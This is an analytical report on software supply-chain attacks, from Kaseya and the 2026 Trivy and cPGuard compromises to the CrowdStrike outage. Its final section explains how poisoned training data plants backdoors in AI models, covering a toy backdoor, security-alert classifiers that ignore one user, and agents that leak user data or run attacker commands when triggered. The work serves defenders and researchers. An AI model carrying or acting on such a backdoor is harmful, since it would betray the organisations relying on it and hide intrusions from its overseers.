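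This was a supply-chain compromise for the service providers' clients, but not for the providers themselves. Attackers exploited a flaw in the providers' servers, one server at a time. The clients did not have that flaw, but a supplier they trusted sent them a harmful program through the channel it normally used to manage their machines. Cisco Talos (2021) therefore counts two related incidents, an attack on the providers followed by a "service supply chain attack" on additional victims. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* (2021) simply describes criminals using a software vulnerability against providers and their customers.

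For the clients, the Kaseya attack counts as a supply-chain compromise through a corrupted service. MITRE's narrower definition would exclude it because nobody tampered with VSA itself. The attack was also close to a trusted-relationship attack, since the attackers used a provider's existing connection to its clients, but they made the provider's own service deliver the ransomware and did not have to enter each client's network themselves. A definition limited to altered builds would leave out this route, which is also open to an attacker who takes over any other kind of hosted service.

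The share of customers breached depends on whether the total includes customers who were never exposed. Kaseya (2021) announced that the attackers had breached only about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers, or 0.14%, and credited its own quick response. But most of those customers were never exposed. Gevers (2021), in *Kaseya Case Update 2*, counted just over 2,200 VSA servers reachable from the internet before the warning went out. Kaseya later reported fewer than 60 breached customers, which is up to 2.7% of that count, a rate almost twenty times as high. The comparison is rough because a customer may run more than one server.

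Quick action reduced the number of reachable servers to below 140 within 48 hours, but it came too late for the customers already hit. Cisco Talos recorded ransomware activity from about 12:30 Eastern time, and Kaseya says it received its first warning at about 2 p.m.

Counting the clients requires one more term in the formula, the average number of clients behind each breached provider. Kaseya estimated that fewer than 1,500 businesses were affected in total. Dark Reading's *Kaseya releases security patch as companies continue to recover* reports that about 70% of the breached customers were service providers, which would be around 42 companies with an average of up to 36 affected clients each. Yet a single provider, VelzArt, reportedly had 200 to 300. Other counts were also higher than Kaseya's. Sophos had evidence of more than 70 affected providers, and Rapid7 (2021) noted that incident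 responders at several firms put the victims in the thousands. The Star's *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021) reports that some outside experts thought Kaseya's estimate was too low. The client total is the least certain number in the case, perhaps because Kaseya had to learn about most of these businesses from its own customers.

| Campaign | Reach | Working copies | Follow-up | Basis of selection |
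|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | Unknown | Fewer than 100 customers | Network name, after installation |
| CCleaner, 2017 | 2.27 million computers | 1,646,536 | At most 40 known | Employer, after installation |
| ShadowHammer, 2018 | Perhaps 500,000 to over 1 million computers | Unknown | Unknown; over 600 addresses listed | Hardware address, before release |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Unknown | Unknown | Over 2,000 companies in Ukraine | Choice of product only |
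| Kaseya, 2021 | Over 2,200 exposed servers | Unknown | Fewer than 60 customers and 1,500 clients, by Kaseya's count | None established |

### Why spies choose and thieves do not

A spy who is noticed at one customer may lose access to all of them, because the investigators there can find the corrupted product and warn everyone else. If each follow-up independently carried a 1% chance of exposing the campaign, the probability of it still being secret would be 67% after 40 follow-ups, 37% after 100, and less than 0.01% after 1,000. The 1% is invented, but any fixed risk would make the probability fall exponentially. FireEye exposed the SolarWinds campaign this way, finding the backdoor while investigating the attackers' activity in its own network. In the ASUS case, Business Today attributes the long delay before discovery to the program's silence on untargeted machines. Kaspersky also attributes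 the delay partly to the valid signatures.

Skilled labour is the other likely constraint, though the evidence for it is weaker. Avast found that the CCleaner operator logged in to the main server 83 times, less often on Saturdays and almost never on Sundays, and concluded that this was somebody's day job. Much of the work was maintenance, such as repairing a crashed database. These findings show that people ran the campaign by hand, but not how many hours an intrusion took or whether the attackers would have pursued more companies with more staff.

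Ransomware doesn't require secrecy or much attention to each victim. REvil's program did the same thing on every machine, and Cisco Talos saw no sign that the attackers stole data first. The attackers had also turned off the program's usual reports to the group's servers. The ransom demands did vary, which suggested to Cisco Talos that the attackers had examined each server's configuration beforehand. But the group also offered to decrypt all the victims' files for $70 million, according to an Associated Press report that Rapid7 cites, so it could have negotiated one sale instead of many.

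Once the first ransom note appears, the attack is no longer secret, so the attacker gains nothing by sparing the remaining victims. REvil could have lost the whole opportunity by waiting, because Gevers' organisation, a Dutch group of volunteer security researchers, had already reported flaws used in the attack to Kaseya, which was working on the fixes. The same logic applied to the automated thefts through the Trivy scanner and cPGuard, a security product for web servers.

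A saboteur can also act on every machine at once, but loses the access by doing so. The NotPetya attackers gave up a valuable position in M.E.Doc, and Cisco Talos inferred from this, with only moderate confidence, that they probably had, or could easily get, another way into the networks they cared about most.

### Did follow-up limit the damage, or did the targets run out?

These cases support the claim that the quiet campaigns stayed small more because the attackers followed up on few infected computers than because they reached few. If every corrupted copy of CCleaner had contacted the attackers, and they had followed up at the same rate, they would have gained about 55 computers instead of 40. If they had followed up on every copy that did make contact, they would have gained more than 1.6 million.

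One can object that the attackers ignored nearly all the infected customers because those customers were worthless to them. Symantec found that 80% of the computers with the corrupted ASUS update belonged to consumers. CCleaner was also a consumer product, but its attackers wanted large technology companies. If so, the attackers stopped because they ran out of targets, and more staff would not have produced more intrusions.

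The two explanations predict different results if a vendor had withdrawn the update early and only a random half of the customers had received it. If the attackers were short of labour, they would have replaced the lost targets with others, and the number of intrusions would hardly have changed. If they were short of worthwhile targets, they would have lost about half of them. The objection is convincing for ShadowHammer, because the attackers wrote their target list before they could see who would install the update.

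The evidence that a shortage of labour limited the attackers is weaker for CCleaner. In the logs, Avast found companies that had interested the attackers but never received the second program. It also found signs that the attackers were looking for more targets, including internet providers and hosting companies that might have given them access to further victims. The attackers could just as easily have run out of time as lacked labour, because the server went offline while the campaign was still running. There is no comparable list of targets for SolarWinds. The GAO considered the customers the attackers pursued to be of high intelligence value, but that doesn't establish how many of the others were worth breaking into.

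Whether a customer is worth attacking also depends on how much work the attack takes. Kaseya described its customers' typical clients as dentists' offices, small accounting firms and local restaurants. A spy would have little reason to spend time on any of them, but REvil could profit from them because each additional victim took almost no extra work. More targets would therefore become worthwhile if AI took over the follow-up and reduced the effort each intrusion took.

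## Why a compromised security tool gives an attacker so much

An attacker's gain from each working copy of a corrupted product depends on what the product is allowed to do on a customer's machines, and security tools are usually allowed to do a great deal. They run with high privileges, can reach passwords and keys, install updates automatically, and often behave in ways that administrators have told other defences to ignore. Customers have good reasons to accept this. A malware scanner without access to protected files would miss anything hidden in them, and one that got its updates a month late would miss a month's new threats.

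Two attacks in 2026 exploited these properties, one through Trivy, the open-source vulnerability scanner, and the other through cPGuard, a security suite for web servers.

### How the attacker got into Trivy twice

Many companies run Trivy in their CI/CD pipelines, on the same machine as the pipeline's credentials. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) dates the attackers' first access to the Trivy project to 28 February. They exploited a misconfiguration in the project's GitHub automation and extracted a privileged access token, which works as a password for programs.

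The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced the project's credentials over a few days, but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to the maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the attacker may have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets during the changeover. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, says more definitely that still-valid credentials let the attacker keep some access.

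On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attacker moved the version tags on two ready-made pipeline steps: trivy-action, which runs the scanner, and setup-trivy, which installs it. All seven setup-trivy tags changed. For trivy-action, the maintainers' advisory gives 76 altered tags out of 77, while Aqua Security gives 76 in its timeline and 75 in its technical description. The figure of 76 fits both accounts' statement that only one tag, 0.35.0, was unchanged.

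Each moved tag pointed to a forged commit with the original's author, date and description. But a commit supposedly from 2021 was built on one from March 2026, and none of the forged commits had the signature that GitHub had added to the originals. Anyone who examined the history could have noticed these flaws, but a pipeline that follows a tag doesn't check for them.

The attacker also used the project's own release system to build a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. They changed the build instructions so that the step that normally fetches the source code downloaded malicious files from a lookalike web address, and they set the release tool to skip validation. As with Orion, the malicious code never entered the main branch, so a review of that branch would have missed it.

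| Component | Exposure window (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | 19 March, 17:43, to 20 March, 05:40 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19 March, 17:43 to 21:44 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 to 21:42 | About 3 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, as Docker images | 22 March, 15:43, to 23 March, 01:40 | About 10 hours |

These times come from the maintainers' advisory. They are hard to reconcile with Aqua Security's statement that the team identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 on 19 March, because pipelines could still pick up malicious code through trivy-action for another nine hours. The last row of the table shows a separate failure. Three days after the supposed containment, the attacker used stolen credentials for Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software packages called images, to publish two more malicious versions. The same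 day, the attacker made some of Aqua Security's internal repositories public.

### A scan that worked as usual

The script the attacker put into trivy-action was 204 lines long. Lines 4 to 105 stole secrets, and the rest was the genuine scanning code. The theft ran first, then the scan, which produced its normal results. A developer who glanced at the pipeline's output would have seen a completed security check.

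On machines that GitHub provides, the script read the memory of the program that runs the pipeline, where GitHub keeps secrets in a recognisable format. On companies' own machines, it searched more than fifty places where people commonly store cloud keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose address misspelled "aquasecurity" by swapping two letters. If the transfer failed and the script had a suitable GitHub token, it created a public repository in the victim's own account and uploaded the encrypted data there.

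The malicious scanner program started the real scan and the theft at the same time. On a developer's own computer, it also installed a second program that survived a restart and regularly checked a server for more code to run. At first the server returned only a link to a joke music video, but by 22 March it was serving a real payload.

Microsoft (2026) attributes the campaign to a group that calls itself TeamPCP. A comment in the malware included that name. Aqua Security notes that the attackers could have planted the comment to mislead, but finds the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools.

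### One cloud key at the European Commission

The best-documented victim is the European Commission, which received the compromised Trivy through its normal update channels. CERT-EU (2026), writing with the Commission's agreement, reports that on 19 March the attacker obtained a key to one of the Commission's accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

The attacker used the key the same day. They ran TruffleHog, a tool that searches for credentials and tests whether they work, and attached a new key to an existing user to make their activity harder to spot. On 24 March the Commission's security centre received alerts about suspicious use of the account and an unusual volume of traffic, and it disabled the keys the next day. The Trivy maintainers had removed the malicious tags long before then, but this did not stop the attacker, who already had a working key.

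The attacker copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data (340 GB uncompressed). The data relates to websites that the Commission hosts for up to 71 clients, 42 of them internal and at least 29 of them other EU bodies, so the exact total is uncertain. These clients could be affected without running Trivy themselves, just as the dentists and accountants in the Kaseya attack were affected without running their provider's server.

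The known contents of the breach are less serious than its volume suggests. CERT-EU counted at least 51,992 files from outgoing email, but most were automated notifications with little or no text. Some were returned messages that could include what a member of the public had written, and the data also contained names and email addresses. CERT-EU was still analysing the databases when it published its account. The attacker did not alter or take down any website. The breach could have been much larger because the stolen key had management rights over other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker had moved into them.

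CERT-EU has high confidence that the attacker got in through Trivy because the dates match, the attacker went after the kind of credentials that the malware collected, and the Commission was running a compromised version at the time. This evidence is circumstantial and does not include a record of the malicious script sending out the AWS key. But a separate, coincidental theft of the key seems very unlikely.

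On 28 March the data appeared on the website of ShinyHunters, a different criminal group. CERT-EU does not explain how ShinyHunters got it. If TeamPCP sold or shared what it stole, the shortage of labour that may have limited the spies in earlier campaigns matters less here, because a thief can pass keys to people who have time to use them. The headline of a Register article cited by CERT-EU gives about a thousand infected cloud environments. Too little is known about most of them to say how many had a similar breach.

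### From Trivy to KICS

Four days after the tags moved, the same thing happened to KICS, another security scanner, which checks the configuration files that companies use to set up cloud systems. Aqua Security's page mistakenly describes KICS as an Aqua product. It belongs to Checkmarx, a separate company, as both Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* and Kurmi (2026) make clear.

Wiz reported that 35 tags on the KICS pipeline step pointed to credential-stealing malware between 12:58 and 16:50 UTC on 23 March. Kurmi found that the main branch looked clean, but every release tag led to a malicious commit. The repository went offline shortly after a user reported the problem. Early reports listed one bad version of Checkmarx's second pipeline step, but Hartman later found that the attackers had compromised all 91 of its tags.

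The evidence that stolen credentials led from one compromise to the next is stronger for some links than for others. The best evidence that Trivy led to KICS comes from Checkmarx. In an update dated 27 April, Checkmarx (2026) called credentials stolen through Trivy the "likely vector" for the break-in to its GitHub repositories and said it was still investigating. Its later timeline lists the stolen credentials as the means of entry, without the word "likely". By then its investigation, with help from Mandiant, was in its final stages, so the firmer wording may reflect what the investigators had learned, but the timeline entry doesn't include the evidence.

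The resemblance between the attacks does not prove that the attacker got into Checkmarx through the Trivy compromise, because the same group could have broken in by another route and used the same malware and the same trick with tags. To settle the question, an investigator would need to show that a particular Checkmarx credential was present in a pipeline that ran the malicious Trivy on 19 or 20 March, and that the attacker used that credential on 23 March.

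The evidence is clearer for Checkmarx, because the company was describing its own accounts. On 30 March the attackers used credentials from the first wave to copy data from its repositories, and criminals published the data on 25 April. On 22 April the attackers used cached credentials, copies that some system had kept, to publish a malicious Docker image of KICS and altered versions of two code editor extensions. As at Trivy, they came back after the vendor had responded to the first attack. Microsoft also lists the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden and the AI model gateway LiteLLM among the products affected by the same campaign.

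Robert (2026), writing about the April attack, describes a compromised scanner as an excellent observation point because teams deliberately run it on their repositories, sometimes where it can reach sensitive settings. Other software makers are the most valuable customers to a thief, since their pipelines hold the keys for publishing software. A scanner's customers can therefore become the suppliers in the next compromise, unlike SolarWinds' customers, where SUNBURST stopped. Estimating the number of intrusions then means applying the formula again to the new product and its reach.

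### cPGuard: root access on about 2,950 servers

The November 2026 attack on cPGuard relied more on the tool's privileges than on what was stored in a pipeline. cPGuard is OPSSHIELD's security software for Linux servers that host websites. Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026) reports that about 2,950 customer servers installed a false update in little more than 70 minutes and ran it as root, the Linux account that can do anything on the machine. The attacker did not have to find a flaw on any of those servers or persuade an administrator to click on anything.

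Duggan (2026), in *cPGuard's Own Update Channel Shipped a Root Backdoor to About 2,950 Servers*, takes this timeline from the company's second notice. The attacker first probed the billing portal at 15:38 UTC on 1 November. An hour later they registered under a false identity and ordered a free trial, which they installed that evening on their own server to study how the product communicates with its licensing system. cPGuard flagged and banned them twice within 35 minutes, but by 22:58 they could run commands on the billing and licensing server. At 02:04 on 2 November they began uploading the false update with a stolen access key, and at 02:08 the first customers' servers installed it.

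The attacker went from the first probe to the upload in just under ten and a half hours. At SolarWinds, about four months passed between the attackers' test run and the real backdoor. OPSSHIELD thinks the speed came from AI tools, which let attackers read unfamiliar code and write custom programs in hours. That may be right, but its only evidence is the speed itself. A practised attacker could do this much in an evening without AI, especially against a product that anyone can install and examine for free. The company still does not know how the attacker obtained the key for uploading updates.

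The update was a short script. It collected password hashes, which an attacker can try to crack by guessing, along with root's command history, the database password where there was one, and cloud storage keys on a few servers. The second notice also lists root's SSH keys, which give access to other machines without a password. The script also left a hidden way to regain root access. That was simple to remove, and OPSSHIELD soon released an update that did so, but customers had the larger task of replacing every credential the script might have copied.

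The figure of 70 minutes may not cover the whole attack. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), the first notice, prints sample log entries in which one server installs five malicious versions between 02:46 and 12:46, a ten-hour span that a difference in time zones cannot explain. The entries may be purely illustrative. If they are real, some servers kept receiving malicious versions long after the first wave, which would fit the company's statement that it detected the attack "within 12 hours".

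The gaps between the same entries are all multiples of two hours, which suggests an automatic check every two hours. If every server checks that often, at times spread evenly, a 72-minute window would catch 60% of those online, and a 144-minute window would catch all of them. The two-hour interval is a guess from a sample, but for any product that checks on a schedule, a longer exposure window catches more servers until it is as long as the interval. By then, every server that was online throughout has already checked, so the vendor can't protect any of them by ending the exposure.

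The attacker is known to have collected data from far fewer servers. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reports an early count of 32 files, each tied to one customer server, or about 1.1% of the 2,950. The count could rise. The attacker also logged in to some servers by hand. OPSSHIELD advises customers it has notified of these logins to rebuild from a clean backup, but no count of those customers has appeared.

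The low count is probably weak evidence of the attacker's intentions. The theft was automatic on every server, but the script sent everything it stole to one place, OPSSHIELD's own licensing server. The attacker had to retrieve it from there, and the company secured the account the attacker was using.

### Activity that other defences ignore

Collecting the stolen files through OPSSHIELD's licensing system also helped the attacker disguise the theft. A cPGuard server would normally contact that system, so customers had every reason to allow the traffic through their firewalls. SUNBURST similarly disguised its traffic as that of a genuine Orion feature.

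Security programs tend to trigger each other's alerts, because a scanner opens thousands of files and holds samples of malicious code, and an administration tool installs programs on machines remotely. Vendors therefore sometimes ask customers to exclude their products' folders from antivirus checks, as Kaseya did for VSA. Sophos pointed out in 2021 that REvil's ransomware arrived in a folder that Kaseya had told customers to exclude, so antivirus software configured that way let it through.

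The Kaseya case is clear, but it is only one case, and VSA is an administration tool rather than a security tool. None of the accounts of Trivy or cPGuard mentions a formal exemption. The malicious Trivy may not have needed one, because scanners normally read every file in a project, and someone would soon turn off an alarm that went off each time. Its connection to a misspelled address was unusual, however, and a defender could have caught that without distrusting the scanner.

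### What the CrowdStrike outage measures

The cPGuard attack had a small reach because cPGuard is a small product. The best evidence of how far a large product can reach is an accident involving Falcon, CrowdStrike's program for detecting attacks. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty Falcon update that crashed the Windows machines that loaded it, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated the next day that the update had affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines.

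The exposure window was only a few minutes longer than the one reported for cPGuard, but the reach was nearly 2,900 times as large. The difference came from the number and kind of machines that had the product installed, since withdrawing an update quickly does little when a popular product installs it within minutes. Privileges also mattered, because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access crashes the whole machine. Even customers who deliberately stayed a version behind received the update, because it was a file of detection data and their settings delayed only new versions of the program.

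The 8.5 million figure is an estimate of machines, and a single company may have tens of thousands of them. The figure is not comparable with SolarWinds' 18,000 customers or with a count of hacked organisations.

The outage also doesn't show how likely an attack through the same channel would be. CrowdStrike released the file through its own systems with its own authority, which an attacker would first have had to obtain. A file also has to do much less to crash a machine than to take control of it. An error in reading detection data was enough to cause the crash. To install a backdoor, an attacker would need the program to treat that data as instructions, or would have to corrupt the program itself, whose updates customers could delay.

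An attacker could reach more machines than the CrowdStrike accident did. The faulty file crashed millions of computers, which made it hard to overlook, and CrowdStrike withdrew it before the working day began in Europe. A backdoor that caused no visible problems could stay in the update channel long enough to also reach the machines that were switched off that night. Orion customers could download the SUNBURST backdoor for about ten weeks.

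### Why Aqua's commercial product escaped

The properties that help an attacker depend partly on design, and Aqua Security's commercial security platform, which includes Trivy, lacks some of them. The company says it has found no indication that the attack affected the platform. The platform uses a separate copy of Trivy's code, which Aqua Security builds outside GitHub, with no shared repositories, pipelines, secrets or signing systems. The company adds changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review. The malicious version 0.69.4 was available for about three hours, so it never reached the platform.

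Aqua Security's statement that it had "no indication" its commercial product was affected is weaker than proof, and Aqua has the most to lose if it is false. Aqua hired an outside firm, Sygnia, to investigate, and repeated the finding on 1 April, when the investigation was nearly complete. Aqua also said at first that the incident appeared isolated to the Trivy project on GitHub, but the attacker was able to publish internal Aqua repositories. The attacker's access therefore went further than Trivy's own code, though this doesn't contradict the claim about the commercial product, which doesn't depend on GitHub.

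It is hard to tell which of the two barriers protected the commercial build. Separate systems kept the attacker from reaching it directly, while the delay kept the poisoned release from arriving by the ordinary route. The delay would have been enough against a release that defenders found within hours. Against something like SUNBURST, which stayed secret for almost nine months, a delay of a few weeks would only have postponed the infection unless the reviewers caught the compromise.

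Homebrew, a popular service for installing software on Macs, compiles its official version of Trivy from the main source code instead of distributing the maintainers' finished file. The attacker had put the malicious code only into the maintainers' release process, so people who installed Homebrew's version received a clean program. A second producer who builds from the same source can therefore protect its users when the first producer's release process is compromised, provided the source itself is sound.

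### Are ordinary developer tools just as useful?

In a pipeline, other kinds of compromised tool would probably give an attacker as much as a compromised security scanner. Trivy's malware did not exploit any privilege specific to scanners. Aqua Security notes that the Linux machines GitHub provides let a program obtain administrator rights without a password. A malicious spell-checker in the same pipeline could therefore have read the same memory and found the same keys.

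Attackers also steal credentials on a large scale without compromising any security product. Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti*, a Czech security digest, describes a campaign that began on 10 November 2026, when an attacker used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to check whether they could change 61,764 repositories. Where they could, the attacker inserted a script that stole the pipeline's secrets and then covered their tracks, often in less than a minute. Researchers at the security company Aikido confirmed thefts from at least 1,835 targets. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* reports that criminals broke into more than 19,000 servers in ten days that same month through a known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. They used AI to find targets, test the stolen credentials and rank them by value.

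That second campaign entered more than six times as many servers as the false cPGuard update reached, and it did so without going through a supplier. Attackers used to exploit flaws slowly, one target at a time. When software does that work, a corrupted update loses much of its advantage, at least for a thief who doesn't care whose credentials they steal.

Compromised security tools give an attacker more of an advantage on a customer's own machines. A flaw in a website usually gives an attacker only the rights of the program that runs the site, and customers can fix it with an update. With cPGuard, the update itself carried the attack and gave the attacker root on every server at once. But other privileged software can give attackers the same advantage. They also successfully used CCleaner and ASUS Live Update, neither of which was a security tool.

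Unlike other software, a security tool produces results that customers rely on to decide what is safe. An attacker who controls a scanner could make it report a vulnerable server as secure or omit a particular piece of malware. The attackers who compromised Trivy had full control of the script that ran the scan, but they used it to steal passwords and left the scanning code intact. A working scan was the best way to hide the theft, and false results would have given them nothing they could sell right away. False results would be more useful to a spy who wanted one flaw to stay open at one customer.

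## Poisoned training data

A spy may be able to make a defensive AI model give false results by poisoning its training data, without breaking into the model's supplier. In the laboratory, poisoned training data can give a model a working backdoor. Experiments so far have not demonstrated the whole route from a poisoned web page to a defensive model that ignores an intruder.

### How a model learns a backdoor

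Suppose Merrow Freight's alert-classifying model was trained on past alerts that analysts had labelled malicious or harmless. For each example, training adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the given label more likely. If a known password-stealing program appears in many alerts labelled malicious, the model learns to associate the program's name with malicious alerts.

An attacker then adds some alerts that mention the same program and a marker, such as an odd folder name, and labels them harmless. Because the two sets of examples differ only in the marker, the simplest way for the model to fit both is to treat the program as malicious unless the marker is present.

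A toy model with three weights shows the arithmetic. It gives each alert a score:

s = −2 + 5x − 8m

Here x is 1 if the alert mentions the program, m is 1 if it contains the marker, and each is otherwise 0. The probability that an alert with score s is malicious is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An alert with neither feature scores −2, a probability of 12%. An alert with only the program scores 3, or 95%. An alert with both scores −5, or less than 1%.

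The marker's weight has no effect when m is zero, so a test on 10,000 alerts without the marker would give the same results as if the backdoor did not exist. An engineer could see the −8 in the toy model's weights, but a language model has billions of weights and spreads what it has learned across many of them.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is how often the model does what the attacker wanted when the input contains the trigger. They also check how often it does so without the trigger and whether it still does its ordinary work. Someone who controls the training can also plant this kind of backdoor directly.

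### A test with security alerts

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tried something very close to the Merrow example. They wrote 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 harmless and 150 malicious, and used nine-tenths of them to train two small public models. For the poisoned version, they added about 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, whose name was the trigger, and labelled them all harmless.

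| Model | Training | Accuracy on ordinary test alerts | Alice's malicious alerts called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoned models had a reliable blind spot for one user and otherwise performed much better than the untrained ones. But the scores could also mean that the poisoned models called every alert harmless and the untrained Qwen model called every alert malicious. About 85% of the alerts were harmless, so a model that called every alert harmless would score about 85%. Both poisoned models scored 82.7%, and the untrained Qwen model scored 17.3%. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would in that case.

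If that is what happened, the poisoned models had stopped detecting attacks altogether, not just those in Alice's alerts, and a team that tested them on a few known attacks would have noticed. This can't be ruled out because Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how the poisoned models classified malicious alerts from other users. They acknowledge that their alerts were much simpler than real ones. The experiment shows that bad labels can make a small model dismiss attacks, but it is weak evidence for a hidden, selective backdoor.

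The same principle applies to machine-learning systems that examine files or network traffic instead of text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, gives the example of an intrusion detector trained on poisoned data. An attacker could later get past it by hiding the trigger in their own traffic. Malware detectors are similarly exposed, because their makers need examples of malicious files, which attackers write.

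### Two hundred and fifty documents

The first and longest stage of training a large language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text. Most of that text comes from the public web, so outsiders can influence pretraining more easily than later stages.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Large models therefore once seemed protected by the volume of their training data.

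Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents in the training data. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

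The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already indicated noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

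One possible reason is that more clean data dilutes the poison, but larger models learn more from each example, so the two effects cancel out. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a different model to switch from English to German. They found it again in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a pretrained model with a smaller set of examples. There, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

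The figure of 250 is for a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training, and Anthropic describes the study's backdoors as simple, with low-stakes behaviours. Gibberish would be of little use against Merrow, because a harness that accepts only "malicious" or "harmless" can pass the alert to a person when it receives nonsense. An intruder would need the model to return a plausible "harmless".

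### From gibberish to actions

Behaviours more useful to an attacker have needed different amounts of poisoned data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned AI agents on records of completed tasks, some of which showed an agent responding to a trigger by sending a user's confidential details to an outside server. One set of experiments used about 4,000 records of an agent calling tools for a simulated retailer.

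Forty poisoned records had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1.02%, and 100 gave a rate of 97.13%. For an agent that browsed websites, the attack first succeeded at 225 poisoned samples and reached a rate of 99.1% at 454. The compromised agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so their performance on those tasks did not reveal the attack. On models with 14 and 32 billion weights, the attack succeeded about 99.7% of the time when 5% of the records were poisoned.

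Fine-tuning data is usually harder for an attacker to reach than the open web, so Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning the pretraining data alone could make a finished agent run an attacker's command. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data.

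The results depended heavily on the kind of trigger. One kind was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a type of file path that would occur naturally on a particular organisation's computers. The largest model produced the malicious command in 92.7% of test prompts with the file path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. For the smallest model, the figures were 13.1% and 2.1%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well on ordinary tests as clean models.

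These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who can wait for one of many users to trigger the backdoor. It is less informative about a single attempt, because a score of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate per attempt as low as 8%.

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, though only for the rare string and with one training run at each level. The attack's success rate fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 1.4% with 0.0005%. The smaller amount was 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different triggers and only Hu and colleagues trained their models further. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that 250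 documents would be enough to make an agent do something useful to an attacker.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

After pretraining and fine-tuning, developers often add preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for good results. Each stage changes the weights and could damage a backdoor the developer doesn't know about.

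The toy model shows why clean training might not remove the backdoor. Clean examples don't contain the marker, so m is always zero and the examples have no effect on the −8. A language model, however, has no separate weight for the marker. Clean training changes weights that the backdoor also uses, so it can weaken the backdoor.

The best-known early result comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them with safety training. One backdoor made the model write vulnerable code. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues report that it stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Souly and colleagues note that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but that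 Hubinger and colleagues did not plant them during pretraining.

Newer results differ on how much of a backdoor survives further training. Zhan and colleagues started with coding agents whose backdoor worked every time and fine-tuned them on clean examples of similar work. The backdoor's success rate fell to 20% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that clean preference training reduced the effect of a backdoor planted during fine-tuning to near zero in models of up to 8 billion weights.

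| Experiment | Later clean training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool-calling agents | Fine-tuning on up to 5,000 examples | Not comparable | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool-calling agent | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Fine-tuning | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Reinforcement learning | 20% | 20% |
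| Sanderson and colleagues, up to 8 billion weights | Preference training | Over 90% | Near zero |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, file-path trigger | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 92.0% | 92.7% |

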